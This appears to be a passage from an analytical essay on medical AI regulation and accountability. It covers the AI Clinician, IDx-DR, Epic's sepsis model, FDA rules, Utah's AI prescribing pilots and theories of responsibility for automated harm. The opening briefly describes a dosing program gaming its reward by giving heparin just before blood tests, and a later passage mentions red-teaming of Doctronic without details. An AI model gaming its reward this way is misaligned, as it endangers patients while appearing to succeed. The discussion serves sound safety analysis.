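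The program never experimented on anyone. Challen and colleagues describe how a program that did might try dangerously large doses of the blood thinner heparin to see whether they worked faster. They also warn that a program may earn its reward without achieving what its designers wanted, for example by giving heparin just before each blood test. Learning from old records avoids such experiments, but it gives the program no data on whether its own advice works.

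### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Researchers estimate how such a policy would perform through off-policy evaluation. They look for patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses and count those with rare treatments more heavily, so that they also stand in for similar patients who were treated differently. If the policy always recommends one dose, a patient who received it at every step has the weight

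w = 1 / (b<sub>1</sub> × b<sub>2</sub> × … × b<sub>n</sub>),

where b is the estimated probability that doctors would choose that dose in that state. Anyone who received a different dose at any step has a weight of zero. The policy's estimated survival rate is the total weight of the survivors divided by the total weight of everyone.

Suppose that 1,000 patients each needed two doses and that only five received both of the recommended ones. For four of these five, doctors chose the recommended dose half the time at each step, so each has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4. One of the four survived. The fifth patient was in unusual states where doctors chose the recommended dose only one time in ten, which gives a weight of 100, and also survived. The estimated survival rate is

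(4 + 100) / (4 × 4 + 100) = 104 / 116 = 90%.

Three of the five patients who received the recommended treatment died, yet the policy appears to save nine in ten. If the fifth patient had also died, the estimated survival rate would have been 3%. Statisticians measure this dependence on very few patients with the effective sample size, which here is about 1.3 patients out of 1,000.

Longer treatment makes the problem worse. If doctors agreed with the program 40% of the time at each of ten steps, only about one patient in 10,000 would have treatment that matched the program's at every step, or roughly two of the AI Clinician's 17,083 patients. Researchers can let the policy occasionally choose other doses so that more patients match, but they are then evaluating a slightly different policy.

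Doctors also respond to things the records leave out, and a larger database does not solve that problem. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to what the program recommended. That could happen even if the advice had no merit, because doctors give the most drastic doses to patients who are already dying, and those doses will be far from almost any moderate recommendation.

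Critics made both points in 2019. In guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care, Omer Gottesman and colleagues advised readers to ask whether a program had all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how large the effective sample was, and whether the program would behave as intended on future patients. Russell Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned an optimal treatment. None of them showed that the doses were harmful, and the data could not settle that either.

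### Sepsis research after the critiques

Other groups used similar methods on other hospitals' records. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, learned a policy from the records of 14 Pennsylvania hospitals, again choosing among 25 combinations of doses, and scored it by weighting past patients. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, wrote that existing approaches "still face a severe evaluation challenge". They proposed a reward also based on known causes of death and treatment guidelines, and a different scoring method, which they also tested on past data.

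The Imperial group then studied the program's safety and how doctors would use it. In 2022 it defined four dangerous situations, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient with very low blood pressure. In three of the four, the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous actions than doctors had taken. The group then retrained it with penalties for such actions. The claim about safety is more modest than the 2018 claim but better supported, because doctors can agree that certain doses are dangerous without knowing which dose is best. In a later experiment, intensive care doctors prescribed for patients in written scenarios drawn from a set of 24. The program's suggestions changed their doses, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect.

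Narrower questions are easier to test on old records, because many more patients' treatment will match a rule for one yes-or-no decision than a rule that makes ten choices among 25 doses. In 2025 a team including Alexandre Kalimouttou and Romain Pirracchio published a study of when to add vasopressin for patients already on another vasopressor. The learned rule would have started vasopressin earlier than doctors did, and in 87% of patients rather than 31%. Among more than 10,000 patients in other hospitals, those whose treatment matched the rule had about a fifth lower odds of dying, after adjustment. The study was observational, so hidden differences between patients could explain the result.

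The nearest thing to a prospective test was a 2023 study in which Chinese researchers let a reinforcement learning program adjust insulin for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre during treatment, but the study had no comparison group, and hospital patients on insulin usually improve anyway. No randomised trial appears to have shown that a learned dosing policy saves lives in sepsis.

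### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a doctor

Diagnosis is easier to check than treatment, because researchers can compare each result with the patient's actual condition. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the images. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Staff photograph the patient's eyes in an ordinary clinic, and a program that uses neural networks recommends either referral to a specialist or another test in 12 months.

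Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, led the trial at ten primary care sites. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no known retinopathy, and the analysis covered 819. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both figures exceeded the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the uncertainty range for the detection rate, 82% to 91%, extended below its target.

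If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, at those rates the program refers 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 people without the disease, so nearly half of referrals are unnecessary. This is tolerable because a specialist examines everyone the program refers, and retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for the next annual test to catch a missed case. The program also gives no result when the photographs are too poor, as they were for about 4% of patients. Challen and colleagues recommend that any system withhold a prediction when it lacks the information to make one.

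The trial measured the system's accuracy, not whether it helped patients keep their sight. A randomised trial published in 2024 came closer to that by measuring whether patients had their eyes examined. It assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an immediate examination by the autonomous system or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, all of the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second. The system's main advantage may therefore be that patients don't need another appointment, rather than how well it reads photographs.

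### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it although no independent test of it had been published. The model only raised alerts, and the FDA had not reviewed it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The probability that the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and 0.5 for random guessing. At the threshold they tested, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it.

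Part of the explanation is that the model used signs of what doctors were already doing, including orders for antibiotics. An alert that comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis can count as a correct prediction, but it doesn't help. In a later Michigan study, published in 2024, the model scored 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture.

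In 2022 Epic released a rebuilt version that relied less on doctors' orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Other hospitals chose different products, including TREWS from Johns Hopkins University, which its developers studied across more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Response times were not randomised, so the patients who received quick responses may have been those whose sepsis was easier to recognise or who were on better-staffed wards. In April 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines laboratory results with other patient data.

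### Software that changes after approval

A manufacturer that changes an approved device in a way that could affect its safety normally has to apply to the FDA again. For a model that improves with new data, this could mean a new application for every round of training. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI products two years later.

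The plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. For example, if the developer of an eye-screening program wants to support a new camera, its plan states how many new photographs it will collect, from which kinds of patients, and how accurate the retrained program must be on images not used in training. If the program passes, the company can release it without asking again. The plan does not apply if the program fails or if the company wants to detect a different disease.

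This suits occasional, tested updates better than a program that keeps learning from every patient. It also leaves the company to run the tests and decide whether it has met the criteria, much as Boeing's own staff checked the 737 MAX for the FAA. Agreeing on the criteria beforehand makes it harder to change them afterwards, but the A320 recall of 2025 showed that an update can pass its maker's checks and still introduce a new fault.

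The FDA had approved earlier insulin dosing software only as part of a complete system in class III, its highest risk category, according to Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019). The agency put Control-IQ in class II, with special requirements that include clinical data and software testing. The maker can then market later versions by showing that they are substantially equivalent to it. The FDA took 68 days to clear Control-IQ+ in 2025, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). The Therac-25's maker had also shown equivalence to get the machine into hospitals, but nobody then required the company to test the software to any particular standard.

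### Decision support that escapes the rules

Some software never goes to the FDA because a 2016 law excludes decision support from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with the kind of medical information doctors normally discuss, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. That professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

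In 2022 the FDA read these conditions strictly and treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency relaxed this in January 2026, saying in revised guidance that it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A program that reads a patient's record, recommends the antibiotic in the hospital's guideline and shows the guideline would therefore probably fall under the exclusion. IDx-DR would not, because it analyses images, and neither would Control-IQ, because it acts on the patient directly. The last condition would be hard for the AI Clinician to meet, since a doctor treating septic shock has little time to review why the program recommends a certain dose for one of 750 groups. The exclusion by itself also does not cover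 software that prescribes without a doctor, as in the pilot programs in Utah.

The argument for the exclusion is that a doctor who can check advice is a safeguard, and that reviewing every electronic guideline would use up the FDA's time for little benefit. But doctors who can check advice may not do so. In the Pakistani trial, ChatGPT's errors misled doctors who could have worked through the cases themselves.

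### Compared with a drug trial

A company that wants to sell a new drug normally tests its safety in small groups, then runs randomised trials on hundreds or thousands of patients. The trials have to show an effect on patients' health or on a measurement that reliably predicts it. Of the systems described here, the insulin controllers came closest to meeting this standard. Their trials were randomised, but small and short. They were also unblinded, because nobody can disguise whether a pump is adjusting itself. The FDA also noted that time in range, the main result for Control-IQ, is not a validated substitute for measuring long-term health. It accepted glycated haemoglobin more readily, as it does for diabetes drugs.

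IDx-DR's makers had to show only that its answers were right. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, applies a stricter principle from the guidelines for judging medical tests, that there is no reason to use even an accurate test unless patients do better. He argues that studies should routinely compare doctors with and without the software. When hospitals began using Epic's model, it had not been shown to be accurate or to help patients.

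Even after a model has passed a trial like those used for drugs, hospitals need to test it on their own patients and keep checking it. Unlike a tablet, which contains the same molecule in every hospital and every year, a model varies in accuracy with the local patients, how staff fill in the records and which version is running. A good trial of the Epic model in one place would not have shown how well it would perform at Michigan.

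Alerts can nevertheless be tested in randomised trials. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced an electronic sepsis alert on 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, in random order, and followed about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, without machine learning.

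## Software that prescribes without a doctor, 2025–2026

An insulin pump adjusts a drug that a doctor has already prescribed, and a sepsis alert only warns staff. American states let only doctors and certain other licensed professionals prescribe drugs. Utah made the first known exception in October 2025, when it agreed to let software from Doctronic, a New York company, renew prescriptions. A year later, software from another New York company, Nolla Health, began writing new ones.

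Utah could do this because a 2024 law created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company's product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. This arrangement, called a regulatory sandbox, is meant to produce evidence on whether the rule should change.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic's software uses a large language model, a machine-learning program trained on text. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes the process:

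1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
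4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor.

The software may not start a drug or change a dose. At launch, it was allowed to renew 192 drugs, from vitamin C to the blood thinner apixaban, but not injections or controlled substances such as opioids. A renewal cost $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

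### How Nolla writes a new one

Nolla's software treats only mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, uses the score and the patient's health details to choose among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that fixed rules block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Some of these rules, such as the one on pregnancy, depend on patients answering honestly because a face scan cannot check them.

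Writing a new prescription is a bigger legal step than renewing one, but here it is probably less dangerous. The wrong acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, while a patient wrongly kept on a blood thinner can bleed to death.

Both pilots reduce doctors' involvement in three stages:

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every renewal in advance, at first for 250 patients in total, now for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Doctors approve every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients |
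| 2 | Doctors review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review prescriptions weekly afterwards, for the next 400 patients |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% each month | Doctors review at least 10% each month |
| Latest known | Stage 1, seven months after the January 2026 announcement | No report of leaving stage 1 by early November 2026 |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. The table follows HealthDay, but *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews, then a weekly sample. The state says two doctors must independently approve each prescription in the first stage.

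Prescribing without a doctor was still mostly a plan. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors were still "in the loop". The company's twelve-month agreement with Utah was due to end in late October 2026, and the state does not appear to have announced an extension by early November.

### What staged review can detect

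A review that finds no serious errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate, as does a test that flight software completes without failing. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate p could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, or 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals. This is the value of p at which (1 − p)<sup>250</sup> is 5%.

The original threshold was even weaker for any particular drug, because 250 patients across 192 drugs averages little more than one per drug. Requiring 250 prescriptions per group is a real improvement. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if those are the groups, doctors will check 2,250 renewals before the last class advances. But the cardiovascular class alone has about 40 drugs. Common tablets for cholesterol and blood pressure could account for most of its 250 checks, and a rarely used drug might advance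 without any.

If the second stage of 1,000 patients turned up no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.3%, although in that stage a doctor would see any mistake only after the prescription had gone out. Monthly sampling is much less sensitive. If the software handled 1,000 renewals a month and got three seriously wrong, a 5% sample would have a 14% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample a 27% chance. Sampling can reveal a general decline in quality, but the state will depend mainly on patients, pharmacists and the company to report harm from rare errors.

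Before it advances, Nolla must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss none of its fixed stopping rules. In a test on 100 patients, software with a true agreement rate of 93% would reach 95% about three times in ten. The state mentions "hundreds of cases", which would make passing by chance less likely.

These calculations also assume that the software stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Each such change would make the earlier reviews weaker evidence about the version in use, as with the A320's software update.

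### What Doctronic's results measure

Before the pilot, Doctronic relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care cases seen by telehealth. The company reported that its software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, or all but four. The study tested urgent care, not prescription renewals, and both of the company's founders co-wrote it.

In the same study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 91 cases the two agreed on treatment but not on diagnosis. That may be harmless if two minor illnesses need the same remedy, but it made agreement on treatment an easy test to pass. Oskowitz nevertheless called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", as Becker's Hospital Review reported. The study cannot support this claim because it compared decisions and did not measure harm.

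In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

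At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second would agree with the software on about 43, leaving 22 that neither doctor approved. Of the 280 referrals, doctors would consider 87 overcautious. The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

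### Why agreement is not safety

The rate at which a program agrees with doctors is a poor measure of safety unless reviewers also report how serious the disagreements were, because it counts a trivial difference of opinion the same as a fatal mistake. If 2% of renewal requests came from patients who should stop taking the drug, a program that approved every request would agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time and miss every dangerous case. Doctronic did rate the seriousness of disagreements, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, none rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" in about the first three months of the pilot.

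Doctors and software can also agree because they lack the same information. The reviewing doctors judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys, both may approve a drug that has become dangerous. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Unlike a pharmacist, the software cannot measure the patient's blood pressure.

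Automation bias can raise agreement too, because the doctor sees the software's recommendation before deciding. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, raised this concern in a letter to Utah's medical board. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and asked for independent, peer-reviewed studies of missed problems, medication errors and wrongly refused renewals. In a fairer test, some doctors would see the patients' full records without the software's answer, and researchers would then follow the patients to see who came to harm.

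Utah considered requiring Doctronic to obtain patients' full medical records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not recent test results or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug, and that this information matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main use. But the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who refuse why.

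One of its reasons was that ordinary practice is often no better informed. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little review of each one, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The comparison is fair for a single short refill, but less so for a system that may renew the same drug several times.

Another reason was that the list of permitted drugs already excluded those for which records matter most. But the memorandum itself says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring current laboratory results before renewing apixaban and two similar drugs. It also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The state later took flecainide and the headache drug butalbital off the list.

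### Lapsed medicines, access and cost

Utah's main argument for the pilot is that people are harmed when they run out of medicine. The memorandum cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year and avoidable costs of $100 billion to $300 billion. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths and costs. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who cannot afford the drug. Others stop because of side effects or forget to take their medicine.

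Access to care is a better argument for prescribing software. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate in the memorandum, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. For someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets, a $4 renewal within minutes could be safer than a careful review next month. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist.

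Neither company has yet shown that its software makes patients healthier. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but doctors were still approving every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how the software would perform without them.

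In the same update, the state said that outside testers had deliberately tried to make the system misbehave (red-teaming). They found potential vulnerabilities, which the state described only in general terms. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that fixed limits would stop the system from supplying controlled substances. However, an atypical user could still lie to obtain an unsuitable drug that is on the list.

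### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that without these reviews a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

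The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also reminded the board that the board's role was advisory. The reply addressed the objection to what the software was doing in April, but not the objection to the third stage, in which most patients would receive renewals that no doctor had seen.

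The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the country, also objected. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in January that AI without a doctor's input posed "serious risks to patients and physicians alike", according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's software does ask about side effects, so the dispute is partly over how well it interprets the answers. Doctors also have a professional interest in keeping the sole right to prescribe, though their clinical objections may still be valid.

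The protest changed how Utah handled the next pilot. The office set up a working group with the board, and Nolla met the board before the state approved the pilot. The board chose a doctor to oversee Nolla's prescription reviews. When Nolla launched, Whyte said AI practising medicine should meet very high standards and that he did not think it could.

### Between the state and the FDA

Prescribing software could fall under both state licensing rules and the FDA's device rules, but Utah can waive only its own. The FDA declined to comment on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said the state would handle what fell under its own authority and leave the FDA to decide what to do. A product can therefore reach patients without any regulator examining it as a device.

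Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla is a device that needed the FDA's permission before launch. The exclusion for decision support does not by itself exempt the software.

She also asks whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe. Federal law allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer them. Utah addresses this by having every prescription carry a licensed doctor's name and identification number. In the later stages, however, that doctor may never have seen the case, and the Doctronic agreement waives certain professional conduct rules for doctors whose names appear on renewals they haven't reviewed. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has over medical marijuana, or might later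 require authorisation.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would settle the second question. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced it in January 2025, after a similar bill in 2023. It would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe if the state authorises it and the FDA approves, clears or authorises the product. An agreement like Utah's would not be enough by itself. Neither bill appears to have left committee.

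Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead let AI developers obtain temporary waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The federal health research agency, ARPA-H, has also launched a programme called Advocate, which is funding the development of AI that can help manage heart disease.

Texas, Arizona, Delaware and Wyoming also have sandboxes, and Doctronic has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. A sandbox only makes such a pilot possible, and no state other than Utah appears to have approved one for prescribing. Utah has also authorised Legion Health and August AI to renew prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another pilot in the state, in which software from Expect Fitness will assign diagnosis codes and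 plan pelvic floor exercises for women. The August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not begun by 8 October 2026, and both companies will need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

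## Who is held responsible

In the last stage of Utah's pilots, a prescription carries the name of a doctor who may never have seen the case. If the drug harms the patient, that doctor, the software company and the pharmacist can each blame the others. Philosophers have argued about such situations since the 1990s, and courts have had to decide some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability and blameworthiness. The differences matter because a company can pay compensation while denying that it did anything wrong.

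### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in a 1996 essay that computing was eroding accountability. In her view, people deserve blame when they cause harm through a faulty action, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restate the four barriers she described:

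- **Many hands.** Several companies, teams, programs and machines contribute to a system, so it is hard to tell whose fault caused the harm.
- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as inevitable, like natural hazards.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** Once people have blamed the computer, they stop looking for the humans behind it. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies keep their rights over a program but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for it.

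Nissenbaum used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as an example of the problem of many hands, in which several people contribute to a harm and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The manufacturer, AECL, left out hardware interlocks, a programmer made mistakes, and regulators cleared the machine because it resembled earlier ones. None of these was enough by itself to cause an overdose.

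But if many people contributed, several may be at fault. A court can also hold a company responsible for its employees' combined work without identifying which programmer was at fault. Nissenbaum largely accepted this. Her remedies included clearer standards of care and strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. The fourth barrier also applies less to safety-critical machines than to office software, since no licence agreement protected Boeing from the families' lawsuits over the 737 MAX.

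Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be 94% accurate. The developers can attribute any wrong diagnosis to the expected 6%, even if poor training data caused it. A count of errors across many patients would show whether the program is less accurate than expected, but not whether one patient's misdiagnosis was avoidable.

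### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum thought that someone was usually to blame but hard to find. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some learning machines there may be nobody to find. His argument has four premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
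2. The maker of a machine that learns during use cannot predict its behaviour, and nobody can read what a neural network has learned as they could read a list of rules.
3. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it has more information than its operator, acts too fast or works where no expert is available.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do their work.

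He concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm these machines cause. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did not choose it.

The first premise requires too much foresight. A drug company cannot predict which patient will have a dangerous reaction, but it still has to test for such reactions and warn doctors. Matthias concedes that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate issue, although it is usually the main one for a medical device. He also dismisses statistical predictions because they do not guarantee that a machine will work on a given occasion, but no safety-critical machine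 comes with such a guarantee.

The second premise does not describe most current products. Developers generally stop a neural network from learning before they release it, and insulin pumps that adapt to a patient do so within limits that engineers set. Makers can therefore test the version they sell, even if they cannot fully explain it. Matthias also exaggerates the contrast with conventional software. He says programmers can always identify its errors, but investigators never established which errors, if any, caused the first three Therac-25 overdoses.

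Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but one can exist without the other. Strict liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm it could not have predicted. This would compensate the patient without showing that anyone deserved blame, so part of the responsibility gap Matthias describes would remain.

### Moral crumple zones

Sometimes people blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After an accident, the operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

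Elish's main aviation example is Air France 447. Regulators certify an autopilot on the assumption that a pilot will take over when it disconnects. If it disconnects as designed and the pilot then loses control, the autopilot has met its requirements and only the pilot appears to have failed. American rules also hold the pilot in command responsible. Elish found that American news reports emphasised the crew's errors and mentioned later, if at all, that Airbus already knew about the problem with the airspeed probes.

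The Therac-25 was her counterexample. Its operators could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and months of inquiries had pointed to the machine by the time the press reported the accidents. She therefore expected operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which they appeared to have had a chance to intervene.

Elish relied on a few cases and a selection of headlines, so she could not show how often operators are blamed for failures they had little control over. Some operators make serious mistakes they could have avoided, and her theory gives no test for telling these operators from scapegoats. AIhub also objects that she overlooks cases where operators prevent a failure and other people credit the technology.

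Two other accidents support her argument in different ways. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the air traffic controller for his part in it. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the controller's company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

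### Cali: a jury divides the fault

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, at night when the crew accepted a more direct approach to save time. They had to descend quickly and reprogram the flight management computer. Their chart labelled a radio beacon called Rozo with the letter R, according to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*. Typing R into the computer listed 12 beacons by distance, but not Rozo, which had to be entered by its full name.

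One of the pilots apparently chose the first beacon on the list, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, about 150 nautical miles away. The autopilot turned left towards it, and the aircraft flew over the mountains for about a minute before the crew noticed. Airline policy required the other pilot to approve such a change, but the cockpit recording contains no sign that this happened. The ground warning sounded 13 seconds before the aircraft hit a ridge. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

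The Colombian investigators blamed the crew, who had continued to descend after realising they were lost. But they also attributed the crew's confusion largely to differences between the codes on the charts and those in the computer, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Crew's Confusion Is Cited in Colombian Plane Crash*.

A federal judge initially ruled that the crew in the Cali crash had committed wilful misconduct. Without such misconduct, an international treaty limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death. An appeals court overturned the ruling and a $565,000 award to one victim's family because a jury should have decided the question of fault, according to CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned*.

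American then sued the two suppliers to recover part of the $300 million that it and its insurers had already paid to victims and families. According to CBS News' *Jury*, after a nine-week trial in June 2000, a jury assigned 75% of the fault to American, 17% to Jeppesen, which had supplied the navigation data, and 8% to Honeywell, which had made the computer. On a total of $300 million, Jeppesen's share would be $51 million and Honeywell's $24 million, although the court still had to decide the actual amounts. American admitted that its crew's mistakes were the main cause but claimed, according to Flight International, that the suppliers had knowingly left the database defect uncorrected for years.

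The verdict shows that a court can divide responsibility among several parties, but not that the shares were accurate. No calculation could establish that the database contributed 17% rather than 10% or 30%. The verdict also did not amount to accountability in Nissenbaum's sense, because neither supplier volunteered to take responsibility. Their lawyers argued that the pilots could have found the right beacon.

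### Panama: the physicists are convicted

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City used planning software from the American company Multidata to calculate how long to leave the radiotherapy beam on. The software could account for up to four metal blocks that shielded healthy tissue, but the doctors sometimes wanted five. In 2000 staff began entering several blocks as a single shape, which the hospital's physicists had found the software would accept. Depending on how they traced the shape, the software gave either the right time or, without warning, roughly twice the right time.

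By the time the problem was discovered in 2001, 28 patients had received overdoses. Experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency attributed at least five deaths to radiation within a few months. They found that the software accepted the unusual entries and that its instructions were unclear, but also that the hospital had not tested the new method or checked the results by hand.

A Panamanian court later convicted hospital physicists of manslaughter. In 2003, Multidata agreed to a US court order that stopped it from making and selling its planning software until it met FDA requirements.

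The physicists partly fit Elish's description, since they were closest to the patients and the court punished them for an accident that better software would have prevented. But they had more control than the Therac-25's operators, because they could check a treatment time by hand in a few minutes, and doing so was part of their job. It is harder to explain why the criminal case was limited to the hospital. A simple software check that rejected overlapping lines would also have prevented the overdoses, and only Multidata could have added it.

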